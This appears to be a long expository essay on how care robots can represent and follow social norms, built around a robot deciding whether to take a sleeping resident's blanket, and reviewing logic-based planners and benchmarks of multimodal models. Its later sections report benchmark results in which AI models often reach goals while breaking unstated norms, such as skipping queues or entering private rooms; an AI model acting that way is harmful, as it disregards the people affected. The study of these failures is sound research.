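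In the blanket case, if the care home has introduced the robot as a carer, Anna can expect it to notice that she is cold before she asks. But Ben is in its care too, and it shouldn't look after one resident by taking things from another while he sleeps. If the robot is an assistant, it should do what Anna asks within the limits of her authority. She can send it to the store room, but she can't authorise it to take Ben's blanket, because the blanket isn't hers. If the robot is a tutor in the middle of a chess lesson, she can't expect it to leave and fetch things, but it should still tell a nurse that she is shivering.

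How residents should treat the robot also depends on its role. Anna's fellow pupils should let a tutor robot finish explaining a move, if only for the sake of the others in the class, but nobody has to sit quietly for an assistant robot. A human carer who has already walked to the store room three times deserves thanks and perhaps a rest. A robot doesn't get tired, and a fourth trip takes only time and battery charge, so it has less excuse than a nurse for just taking the closest blanket.

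Some human behaviour is acceptable only because of a relationship that a robot lacks. If Ben's oldest friend took the blanket and said "Ben won't mind", the third resident would probably believe him, since he and Ben have borrowed each other's things for years. A robot could learn to do the same by watching him, but it would not have the friendship that makes it acceptable.

A robot's relationship with a resident usually also involves a company. A companion robot may behave like the resident's friend while its maker stores what the resident tells it, an arrangement a real friend would not make. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered". They note that their model describes the norms people have but does not show that those norms are right.

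### Designing for the norms people hold for robots

A designer cannot approve a robot's behaviour just by asking whether a good person would do the same. People blame a robot that does nothing to divert the train more than a repairman who can't bring himself to divert it. Similarly, a shop worker can complain about his back, and Ben's friend can borrow the blanket, but a robot that did the same could break the norms people hold for it.

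Giving every robot a special rule, such as "save the greatest number", would be just as risky, because people's judgements vary with the robot's appearance, whether it acts or only advises, and whether the person who dies is a means of saving the others. Designers need to know what people expect of the particular robot in its particular job.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations. They let researchers replace a person with a robot and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do in a real workplace. But readers usually know exactly what will happen if the robot acts, and their ratings have no consequences for them. They also have to imagine the robot, and the studies of appearance suggest that what they imagine can change their judgment. A bystander in a real situation can see the robot but may not know why it is acting.

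Researchers have to rely on stories to study the mining dilemma because nobody could stage it for real, but they could stage the blanket case. With Ben's agreement, a care home could have the robot borrow his blanket on some afternoons and go to the store room on others. The staff could then ask the other residents what they thought of the robot, and notice whether any of them had started keeping their own things out of its reach.

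## How can a robot represent norms and choose by them?

A researcher could steer the robot by remote control in an experiment with Ben's blanket, as Neto and colleagues did with Dash. But a robot that works in the care home every day has to choose for itself, so someone has to put the norms about blankets into a form a program can use.

In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted the ways a robot can represent norms and choose by them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. In a top-down design, programmers give the robot a moral theory or a list of rules, and the robot works out what the theory or rules require in each situation. "Never take what is on someone's chair" and "do whatever produces the most good" are both top-down rules. In a bottom-up design, the robot learns from examples or feedback. It might watch the nurses for a month and find that they nearly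 always go to the store room. A hybrid design gives the robot some principles in advance and lets it learn the details.

*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, explains that Wallach and Allen thought top-down theories were either too simple to match people's moral intuitions or too demanding to compute. They saw more promise in a hybrid based on virtue ethics. Designers would name a virtue, such as consideration, and the robot would learn from particular cases what considerate people do. Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold disagree. They want people to be able to trace how a robot reached its decision, which they think requires explicit rules or utilities. Kuipers replies that they underestimate how complicated the world is.

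If Ben complains about the blanket, the staff can check an explicit rule much more easily than a pattern learned from a month of video. Before the robot can apply the rule, though, it has to recognise that the heap of wool is a blanket, that the chair is Ben's and that he is asleep. Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising these things, but learning from examples works fairly well.

### The parts of moral competence

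Malle and Scheutz start from what morally competent people can do, and consider whether engineers could build each ability into a robot. People have a system of norms and a vocabulary for discussing them, with words such as "fair", "rude" and "on purpose". They use moral cognition to notice that someone has broken a norm and to judge how serious the violation was and who is to blame. They can use their norms to choose an action, and then carry it out. They also communicate by explaining themselves, apologising and objecting to what others do.

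A robot could have some of these abilities without the rest. It might always make a good choice about the blanket but be unable to tell Ben why it woke him. Another robot might recite the rule against borrowing but not notice when it is about to break that rule. Malle also accepts that even a fully competent robot would leave some ethical questions open, such as whether the home should have hired another nurse instead.

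### Norms in logic

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is an obvious way to write norms down, but it handles conflicts between them badly. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that in standard versions a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Suppose the robot ought to bring Anna a blanket immediately and ought to leave Ben's alone, but his is the only one within reach. By one standard principle, if the robot ought to do each of these things, it ought to do both. Doing both is impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. By another standard principle, the robot ought to do whatever follows from what it ought to do, so it ought to do everything, including setting off the fire alarm.

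Logicians call this normative explosion. They can prevent it by weakening the principles, but then they have to give up something that seems obvious, such as the idea that people are obliged to do only what they can do.

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead use linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events and has no symbol for obligation. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "at some time", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

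- G ¬takeBens means that the robot never takes Ben's blanket.
- G (annaCold → F annaHasBlanket) means that whenever Anna is cold, she has a blanket at that moment or later.
- ¬speakToBen U benAwake means that the robot doesn't speak to Ben until he is awake.

The formulas have to be exact. The one about Anna sets no deadline, so a robot that brought her a blanket months later would still satisfy it. A designer who wants her to have one within two steps has to add that deadline, for example with X.

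Each norm in Kasenberg and Scheutz's system consists of a formula and a numerical weight that represents the norm's importance. The robot tries to make all the formulas true. If it can't, it uses the weights to decide which norms to break.

### From a cold resident to a choice

A norm-guided planner would handle the blanket case in six steps: detect the context, activate the norms that apply, generate plans, score each plan's breaches of those norms, choose a plan, and explain it.

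To detect the context, the robot has to establish that Anna wants a blanket, how cold she is, whose chair the nearest blanket is on and whether Ben is asleep. It then activates the norms about possessions, sleep and promptness, but not the one about quiet after ten, because it is three in the afternoon. The possible plans are to take the blanket, to wake Ben and ask, or to go to the store room. If the robot doesn't know that the store room exists, it can't choose that plan, however good its norms are.

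To score the plans, suppose that helping Anna adds 10 points, taking Ben's blanket subtracts 8, waking him subtracts 5 and each minute of delay subtracts r. Taking the blanket requires no time, waking Ben takes one minute and going to the store room takes four. These numbers are illustrative.

| Plan | Score | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Ben's blanket | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
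| Wake Ben and ask | 10 − 5 − r = 5 − r | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Go to the store room | 10 − 4r | 6 | 2 | −6 |

If Anna is only a little chilly and r is 1, the robot should go to the store room. It should wake Ben if r is 2, and take the blanket without asking if r is 4. In general, going to the store room is best when r is below 5/3, waking Ben is best when r is between 5/3 and 3, and taking the blanket is best when r is above 3.

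The table assumes that Ben says yes. If he refuses, the robot has woken him for nothing and still has to walk to the store room, which gives a score of 5 − 5r. When r is 2, that score is −5, and waking him beats the other two plans only if the robot is more than 87.5% sure that he will agree. A robot that has met Ben before may have a good idea of how likely he is to agree, but a new one should probably let him sleep.

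The robot may also be unsure whose blanket it is. Suppose taking it carries a penalty of 8 if it is Ben's and none if it belongs to the home. When r is 1, taking it scores better than using the store room whenever the robot thinks the blanket is more likely to be the home's than Ben's. A robot that is 60% sure the blanket is the home's will take it, and in four out of ten such cases the blanket will be Ben's.

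Some designers will think that a robot should never take a sleeping man's blanket, however cold someone else is. They can use a strict ranking that puts the ban on taking above everything else, so the planner removes any plan to take the blanket before it compares the others. The robot's choice stays the same when r is 1 or 2. When r is 4, the robot now wakes Ben, because 1 is better than −6. Ben loses some sleep but still decides whether to give up his blanket, and the other residents can rely on the robot to ask before it takes their things.

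The ban also reveals an easy mistake in scoring, which is to give doing nothing a score of 0. When r is 6, waking Ben scores −1 and the store room scores −14, so a planner that makes this mistake will do nothing and leave Anna without help when she is coldest. If she would have to wait 30 minutes for a nurse, doing nothing should score −180, and the robot should wake Ben.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the best-known strict ranking. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. *Programmed to do good* (Fink, Maresch and Gartner, 2023) points out that the laws don't tell a robot how to distribute harm between people. They therefore don't help with Anna and Ben, where the robot must choose between two people's small discomforts. A strict ban on taking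 does settle that case, but it would still forbid taking if Anna were dangerously cold and Ben wouldn't wake. The designer could rank danger to life above the ban, but would then have to specify how much danger is enough to override it.

The last step is to explain the choice. The robot might tell Ben, "I'm sorry I woke you. Anna was very cold, and I didn't want to take your blanket without asking." This mentions both the norm the robot broke and the norms that led it to do so. The robot can report them because its planner represents each norm separately. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) discusses such conversations. The explanation should come from the calculation that produced the choice, because a pleasant reason made up afterwards would mislead Ben, even though it would sound just as good.

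### A vacuum cleaner with four norms

The blanket planner makes one choice and then stops, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner handles norms that apply all the time, in a world where the robot can't be certain what will happen next. They tested it on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't injure people or let them be injured (40,000).

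At every step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight, and the penalty counts for 1% less with each step into the future. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that will evaporate in three steps, and vacuuming it would damage the robot. Leaving the floor wet costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 3, while vacuuming the puddle costs 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if the person makes a mess there. In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and at each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in and getting hurt. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, or 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot but costs only 200, so the robot vacuums it.

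The result is stranger when the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. Never cleaning up the glass adds a penalty of 1 per step for the dirty floor, which sums to only 100 because later steps count for less. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass there.

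Interrupting is sensible, but leaving the glass there forever isn't, at least in a building where someone else might walk in. The robot leaves it only because of the discount. If each step counted for 0.5% less than the one before, instead of 1%, the penalty for the dirty floor would be 200, the total would be about 204 and the robot would vacuum. Few designers would expect such a small change in a setting to decide whether a robot leaves broken glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

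The weights also do not rank the norms strictly. The robot treats injuring a person as 200 times worse than damage to itself, so it would accept an injury risk of up to 0.5% to avoid certain damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention strict rankings as possible future work.

Their method would be hard to use in a care home. The robot can keep or suspend each norm, so every extra norm doubles the number of combinations. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give over a million. Activating only the relevant norms would help, if the robot could identify them. The planner also assumes that the robot can see everything and knows how likely each event is. The simulations show that a robot with suitable weights can behave reasonably, but a programmer still has to choose the weights. Researchers are still working on norms for agents that learn from rewards, for example in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement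 Learning Agent* (2026).

### Learning norms by watching people

A robot could also learn norms from what people do. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Critics object that people find such rewards hard to understand or correct, and that rewards can't express some goals that depend on the order of events.

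In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) look instead for a temporal-logic formula, which a person can read. A good formula is short and fits the behaviour much better than it fits random behaviour. To measure the fit, they count the time steps they would have to delete from the record to make the formula true, again giving later steps less weight.

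Suppose a nurse fetches 30 blankets and takes only one of them from somebody's chair. If she had chosen at random among the robot's three plans, she would have taken about ten from chairs. "Never take a blanket from a chair" therefore fits her behaviour much better than it fits random behaviour, with one exception instead of ten. "Never fly to the store room" has no exceptions, but random behaviour would have none either, so it explains nothing. The robot could add a clause to excuse the one blanket she took from a chair, but the longer formula would score lower for its complexity. Kasenberg and Scheutz search for good formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best. They demonstrated the method in two simple simulated worlds.

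They also distinguish between explaining what happened and explaining what the person expected to happen. If the nurse sets off for the store room and finds it locked, Anna stays cold. A robot that considered only the outcome might conclude that no norm required the nurse to help, so it would do better to consider where she was trying to go. Either way, the method assumes that the person the robot watches knew the rule. A visitor who doesn't know how the home works would be a bad example to learn from.

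A robot can also learn very little from behaviour about how important a norm is. Suppose it sees the nurse go to the store room every time, and knows that helping is worth 10 and that each minute subtracts 1. Going there scores 6, so the robot can infer that the penalty for taking the blanket is more than 4. A penalty of 5, a penalty of 500 and an absolute ban would all fit her behaviour equally well. The robot could learn more by watching her when a resident is dangerously cold, but this should rarely happen in a decent care home.

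The robot also cannot see why she goes there. She may be following a norm about other people's things, or she may think that the blankets on chairs need washing. On Bicchieri's definition, the difference depends on what she believes others do and expect. Malle suggests that a scolding would be good evidence of a norm, but nobody scolds anyone when everyone complies. Even if there is a norm, it may not apply to the robot in the same way, because residents may let a nurse move their things but object if a machine does. A robot that learned from the staff who take blankets from residents with dementia would learn to take them too.

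The simplest way to fill many of these gaps is to tell the robot or let it ask. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining their planner with instructions in ordinary language. "You can use the blue blankets, but the others belong to people" would teach a robot something it might not learn from a month of watching. Multimodal models have learned a lot about norms from text, but they still have to identify which ones apply to a given scene.

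### Kuipers on trust

Kuipers thinks robots need norms because people will have to trust them. A society becomes richer when its members cooperate, and to cooperate they must trust each other. To trust people is to accept that they could harm you, because you expect that they won't. Norms make this expectation reasonable. When hardly anyone steals, for example, everyone can spend less on protecting their belongings. Kuipers argues that societies have morality because they need trust, whereas people often think of morality as the foundation and trust as its result.

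Kuipers contrasts this with the standard textbook view that a rational agent maximises its expected utility. He accepts that utility could in principle include equality or everyone's welfare, but such measures are hard to build, so designers usually let utility represent the agent's own reward. An agent like that will exploit anyone who is vulnerable. If the robot's only goal were to earn a point for each request it completed quickly, it would take Ben's blanket every time. If several such agents shared a kitchen, none would clean it.

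This is a good objection to leaving Ben out of the calculation, but not to maximising as such. The blanket planner also picks the highest-scoring plan, but it subtracts 8 from a plan's score for taking the blanket.

Kuipers also objects that good utility models take too long to build, and this objection does apply to the blanket planner. Experts need a long time to model a single medical decision, because they have to list the outcomes, estimate the probabilities and ask patients what they value. A robot in a common room doesn't have time to do that while Anna is cold. Kuipers therefore proposes a hybrid that acts first on remembered cases. Each case records a situation, what somebody did, what happened and whether the result was good or bad. For example, the robot may remember that someone once took a cushion from a sleeping woman, who woke up upset, and that someone else fetched a spare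 one and pleased everybody. It avoids the first action and adapts the second. When it has time, it evaluates the result and stores a new case. Over a longer period, it can turn groups of similar cases into rules.

The difficult part is deciding which cases are similar. In a camera image, a blanket on Ben's chair looks much like one on an empty chair, but the moral difference is large. Kuipers lists this as one of several open research problems, and he presents a sketch rather than a working robot.

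His most practical advice is to learn from near misses. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child is running after it, and so may avoid the choice that discussions of self-driving cars often focus on, between hitting a pedestrian and sacrificing the passengers. After a near miss, a robot can look for an earlier decision that would have avoided the problem. Once Anna has been cold on three afternoons, it could put spare blankets in the common room after lunch, which would help her and Ben more than any adjustment to the weights.

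Kuipers expects people to trust robots that consistently follow norms. He adds that if several cars share the same ethical knowledge, each car's behaviour is evidence about the others. But he also cites a study by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted a robot's bad advice in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. A designer therefore can't treat residents' trust as proof that the robot's norms are good.

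### Universal laws and 188 people's choices

Fink and colleagues go further than Kuipers and argue that no calculation of utility can justify what an individual robot does. They propose using Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only on a rule they could want everyone to follow. Before each action, the robot would run a simulation to test whether one would want that action to become a general law. It could go ahead only if the result also agreed with the consensus of public debate, which software would extract from scientific publications and the media.

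Taking Ben's blanket seems to fail this test, because if everyone took blankets from sleeping people whenever somebody else was colder, nobody could count on keeping a blanket while asleep. But a narrower rule, "take a sleeping person's blanket if someone is in danger from the cold and there is no other", would probably pass. The result depends on how the robot words the rule, an old difficulty for Kant's test.

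One argument Fink and colleagues give against utility is that a perfectly rational robot would act in its long-term interest anyway, so it would need no rules. Lewis's work on conventions shows why this is wrong, since even rational people with the same interests need a rule about which side of a corridor to take. The universal-law test doesn't provide one, because "everyone keeps right" and "everyone keeps left" both pass. Public debate might settle it, but is unlikely to mention a particular corridor. Using the media at all is also in tension with Fink and colleagues' claim that no one can infer what a robot ought to do from past data.

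The test also doesn't account for what happens when other people don't follow the rule. Cleaning the shared kitchen is a fine general law, but a robot that always follows it may end up cleaning for everyone. Reputation plays no part in the test either. The third resident can see that the robot took the blanket, but not which rule it tested in its simulation. Fink and colleagues say they offer a framework, not a set of rules, and they report no experiments. They expect the framework to need a lot of data, computing power and money, and suggest funding it with a tax on each robot sold.

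Victor, Yun and colleagues took a bottom-up approach in *Towards a moral robot* (2024). In an online game, 188 people decided how to distribute rewards, effort and risk between individuals. The researchers then trained an XGBoost model to predict these decisions. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In a kind of Turing test, people considered the model's decisions morally acceptable and similar to those of humans. The researchers also put the model into a robot that divided tokens for reward, effort and risk between pairs of people according to their physical characteristics. They continued the work in *Socially Aware Robot for Reward, Effort, and Risk Distribution* (2026).

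The characteristics include age and sex. It may be considerate to give the heavier work to the younger of two people, but if the participants tended to give women smaller rewards, the model would learn to do the same. Judges with the same habit would find its decisions acceptable. The Turing test adds evidence of what people approve of to observations of what they do, but their approval may also be biased.

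The Montpellier model could help people coordinate, because residents can guess what it will decide if it divides tasks roughly as most people would. But it doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, so it doesn't help when the nurse and the robot each think the other is fetching the blanket. Physical characteristics also contain no information about reputation. Suppose two women of the same age want the last armchair, and one has spent years helping her neighbours while the other has always refused. A robot that judged them by age and sex would treat them alike. To tell them apart, it would need a record of what each had done and an assessment rule for judging it.

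## Do current AI models notice unstated norms?

The designer of the blanket planner had to write down the norm against taking Ben's things before the robot could weigh it. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text and can plan a robot's actions from them, has already learned about borrowing, queueing and knocking from its training data. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) contrast such models with systems built on hand-written logic, which they consider limited to simplified settings.

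The new difficulty is that nobody can list the norms a model has learned or be sure that it will apply them at the right time. If someone asks the model whether a robot may take a blanket from a sleeping man's chair, it will probably say no. But Anna only asks for a blanket, so the model has to work out from a picture of the room that a norm about other people's things applies.

### Recognising norms in stories

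Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether models could recognise norms when asked about them. They used 30 short stories about five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some versions the characters kept the norm, and in others they broke it, with or without a reaction from bystanders. The researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about each story and each strip, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

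On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions about the texts correctly and 83.6% of those about the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% and 92.5%. In the hardest stories, someone scolded a bystander for not scolding the culprit.

These scores measure agreement with two of the researchers, who decided the correct answers together. Two outsiders each checked the answers for one norm and agreed with nearly all of them. The more important limitation is that the first question, "What is the norm?", reveals that there is one.

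### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow social norms that their instructions don't mention. It used 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the model was given an ordinary goal, such as going to a bin across the road, which it could reach by either respecting or breaking a norm. The scene contained evidence that the norm applied, such as a marked crossing. The model saw the scene from the robot's point of view, with a number on each object, and planned by choosing from a fixed list of actions.

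GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene, for a total of 1,650 trials. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but obeyed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the trials with two kinds of hint. A category hint named a broad type of norm, as in "Please follow traffic rules." The other hint stated the rule itself, in this case to use the crossing. The category hint raised compliance to 43.9% and the stated rule raised it to 63.8%, though results varied widely between tasks.

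| Dimension | Task | Obeyed with no hint | With category hint | With rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Crossing a road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Public rules | Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Etiquette and interaction | Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Etiquette and interaction | Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Etiquette and interaction | Approaching someone before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
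| Resource responsibility | Turning off a tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Resource responsibility | Returning a shared mop | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Resource responsibility | Washing a used bowl | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Privacy and ownership | Staying out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Privacy and ownership | Leaving a host's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Social relationships | Letting an elderly person rest first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

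Chowdhury and colleagues' stories also included queueing and consideration for elderly people, and older models usually recognised these norms. The newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested rarely acted on them without a hint. The two studies used different pictures and models, but GPT-5.4 has very probably learned about queues.

The two scores of zero may make the models look worse than they are. In both tasks, the norm requires an extra step after the goal is complete. A model cleaning the floor may stop when the floor is clean and leave the mop where it is. Many people would also leave a bowl for later, and Zhao and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

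Stating the rule barely helped with road crossing, so the problem there is different. The list of actions has a command for walking to an object but none for choosing a route, so some models may have correctly identified that they should use the crossing but failed to include it in a plan.

### Noticing or knowing?

The improvement from category hints is good evidence that models often fail to apply norms they have learned. A reminder to be considerate doesn't specify what to do when someone is in the way, so a model that gives way after the reminder must have already learned that rule.

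Zhao and colleagues also compared several kinds of help for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro. One was a written description of the relevant facts in the scene, such as the people standing in an orderly line near the pickup point. Another was a set of five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a large collection of social norms.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Obeyed the norm | Did both |
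|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint written by a smaller model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description tripled compliance, even though Gemini could already see the scene. The retrieved norms made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble finding the relevant evidence in a scene than accessing general norms.

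This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the descriptions. Some of them include more than facts. The one for the private bedroom, for example, tells the model to consider whether it should go in even though the door is open, which nearly states the norm. Even the neutral descriptions reflect a person's judgement about which facts matter. A list of everything in the room, including the curtains, would have been a fairer test of whether Gemini could pick out the relevant fact.

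The retrieved norms may also have been poor. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 155,000 norms collected from workers in the United States, who specified the settings, roles and other conditions in which a behaviour was expected, acceptable or unexpected. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and for someone to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink it while serving customers, so a search program can easily find a norm about the right object in the wrong situation. Outside raters also judged only about half of the entries they checked to be fully correct. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the five norms retrieved for each scene were relevant, so the rule Gemini needed may not have been among them.

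When Gemini did receive the right rule, it complied about as often as when it received the right facts. So it seems to have had trouble connecting the scene with the norm, and a relevant fact or rule often helped. In the common room, "that blanket is on Ben's chair" and "don't take other people's things" might work equally well, but five norms about bedding probably wouldn't work as well as either.

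Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, NormPredictor, to write a hint from the picture and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2%. It was trained on new pictures of the same eleven tasks, so it only had to recognise which of eleven familiar norms applied. It might do much worse on a task outside those eleven, such as one involving a blanket.

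### Seeing the scene but misjudging it

A model can also notice everything relevant and still choose badly. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos. Models had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The person filming should help but could also get stuck, so the best answer is to step onto dry ground first.

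The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly less than it would have by giving the same answer every time, so its higher score with the video didn't come just from clues in the wording. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between newer models and people may be smaller.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. For example, a model might identify the mud and the hiker correctly but give too much weight to keeping a safe distance. The stronger of the two models they examined made proportionally more mistakes in deciding which norm should take priority.

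They also found that retrieval can help. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it received five examples from similar situations, but only to 41.3% with random examples. Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *RobotEQ* that adding outside social knowledge consistently improved models' judgements of what a robot should do in a pictured situation.

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' if we separate two meanings of "noticing". A model may fail to detect that the blanket is on Ben's chair, or it may detect this but not treat it as relevant. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the second failure is common when the instruction mentions only a goal. Rezaei and colleagues asked the models for the most appropriate action, which already directed them to consider norms, and examples from similar situations could help them decide which norm mattered most.

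### Obeying the norm but failing the task

A plan can obey a norm and still fail to achieve its goal. In the three-model trials, this happened in 4.4% of plans with no hint, 9.4% with the category hint, and 13.2% with the stated rule.

In the clearest case, the model is lost and needs directions. Some people nearby are talking to each other, and another person is free. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule against interrupting, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of plans that both obeyed the rule and reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule stated, the model obeyed it but never asked anyone for directions. A care robot that behaved like this would leave Ben's blanket alone but fail to warm Anna.

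Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify the reasons for failure. As the hints became more explicit, failures to recognise the norm dropped from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5%, while failures to balance the goal and the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A researcher who checked 120 of these labels agreed with 81%, but could see GPT-4o mini's answer while checking, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

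The increase doesn't necessarily mean that hints make models worse at balancing the norm and the goal. Under every condition, about a fifth of the plans that obeyed the norm missed the goal (18% with no hint and 21% with either hint). Much of the increase may come from models that previously ignored the norm and now have to fit it into their plans.

### Newer models and robot footage

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested newer models in 750 episodes of simulated household life. Each model controlled a robot that could speak, search rooms and carry things, and a separate model produced some of the residents' reactions. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of the episodes, and GPT-4o passed 24.3%. Most of the researchers work at LUDO Robotics or the games company Krafton.

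This is a large improvement, but it isn't directly comparable with the 24.7% in Zhao and colleagues' trials. In Kim and colleagues' episodes about norms, the model has already received the household's rules, such as not speaking to someone on a work call. It has to remember the rule and find an acceptable way to finish the task, so these episodes mainly test whether it can apply a norm. The best models passed 87% of the episodes about a Korean family's New Year customs. They did almost as well when Kim and colleagues reversed some of the rules, for example by having children served before their elders, so they weren't just relying on what they already knew about Korea.

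The safety episodes are a better test of noticing. In one, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot knows what is in the cup, but refusing isn't enough because the child can still reach it, so to pass, the robot has to move the cup without being told to. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 86% of these episodes. Models still made basic mistakes, such as leaving broken glass on a counter, but the results suggest that the newest models often act on hazards nobody has pointed out. The results don't show that the same models would notice a breach of etiquette, which is usually less obvious than broken glass.

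Models had more difficulty when several residents wanted different things, and even GPT-6 Astra passed only 77% of those episodes. Six models averaged 87.4% on remembering people's preferences and history but 66.1% on reasoning about what other people knew or believed. The blanket problem requires both, since the robot has to remember whose blanket it is and realise that Ben, who is asleep, has not agreed to lend it.

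Scores also depend heavily on the software around a model. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the ordinary household episodes with a minimal connection to the simulated robot, and 79.5% after Kim and colleagues improved its tools, memory and instructions. With the minimal connection, the model often wrote a suitable reply but didn't use the command to say it aloud. A low score can therefore mean that a model chose well but couldn't carry out its choice.

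There is much less evidence from physical robots. Rezaei and colleagues included 11 questions based on video from a robot's camera. GPT-4o got both the action and its justification right on one question, or on five when it was given similar examples. People got eight right. Eleven questions are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the model was answering questions about the footage, not controlling the robot.

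### From test scenes to a common room

Simulated scenes let researchers change the hint while keeping everything else the same, which would be difficult in a real home. But they leave out much of what makes real scenes hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues gave models a clear picture with the objects labelled, whereas a care robot may see only a corner of Ben's blanket behind someone's walking frame. Real pictures that could test a robot's social judgement are also hard to find. Fang and colleagues searched several image collections and found only about 200, so most of their scenes are synthetic.

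Zhao and colleagues built each scene around one norm and checked that a model could obey it and still reach the goal. The equivalent in the blanket case would be guaranteeing that the store room is nearby. Such a test would show whether the robot respects Ben's belongings, but not what it does when the walk takes twenty minutes and Anna is shivering. Whoever writes the test also decides which norm it measures and whose norms count as correct, so a robot that woke Ben to ask might fail a test designed around letting people sleep but pass one designed around ownership.

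The hints are more helpful than a real robot's instructions would be, because each one names the right kind of norm for its scene. A care home could give its robot a permanent instruction to respect people's belongings, privacy, conversations and sleep, but the robot would still have to work out which of these mattered at a given moment. Kim and colleagues told their models to act as a considerate member of the household, but this instruction, along with labels for familiar faces and other changes, raised the average pass rate by only about two points.

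The tasks are also short. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most three rounds of planning and action, so a model had little time to discover and correct a mistake. A real robot could return the mop ten minutes later or apologise to Ben when he woke up, but it could also repeat the same mistake every afternoon.

None of these tests measures how people's trust changes after the robot behaves badly. Kim and colleagues' episodes cover a simulated week, and the models can use what residents said on earlier days. But the history given to the model before each episode shows the robot always behaving correctly, even if it failed. If the robot took Ben's blanket on Tuesday, Wednesday's history would omit this, and the third resident would have no reason to move her things out of the robot's reach.

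## Should a robot care about its own reputation?

Suppose the robot takes Ben's blanket on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the third resident won't let it into her room. Reputation could affect the robot's choices in three ways. The robot could use other people's reputations, for example by remembering that Carl never returns what he borrows. It could predict how people will judge an action, and so expect the third resident to object. Or it could value its own good reputation, so that her disapproval, like Ben's loss, counts against taking the blanket. A robot can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it could predict disapproval without having any reason of its own to avoid it.

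### Using other agents' reputations

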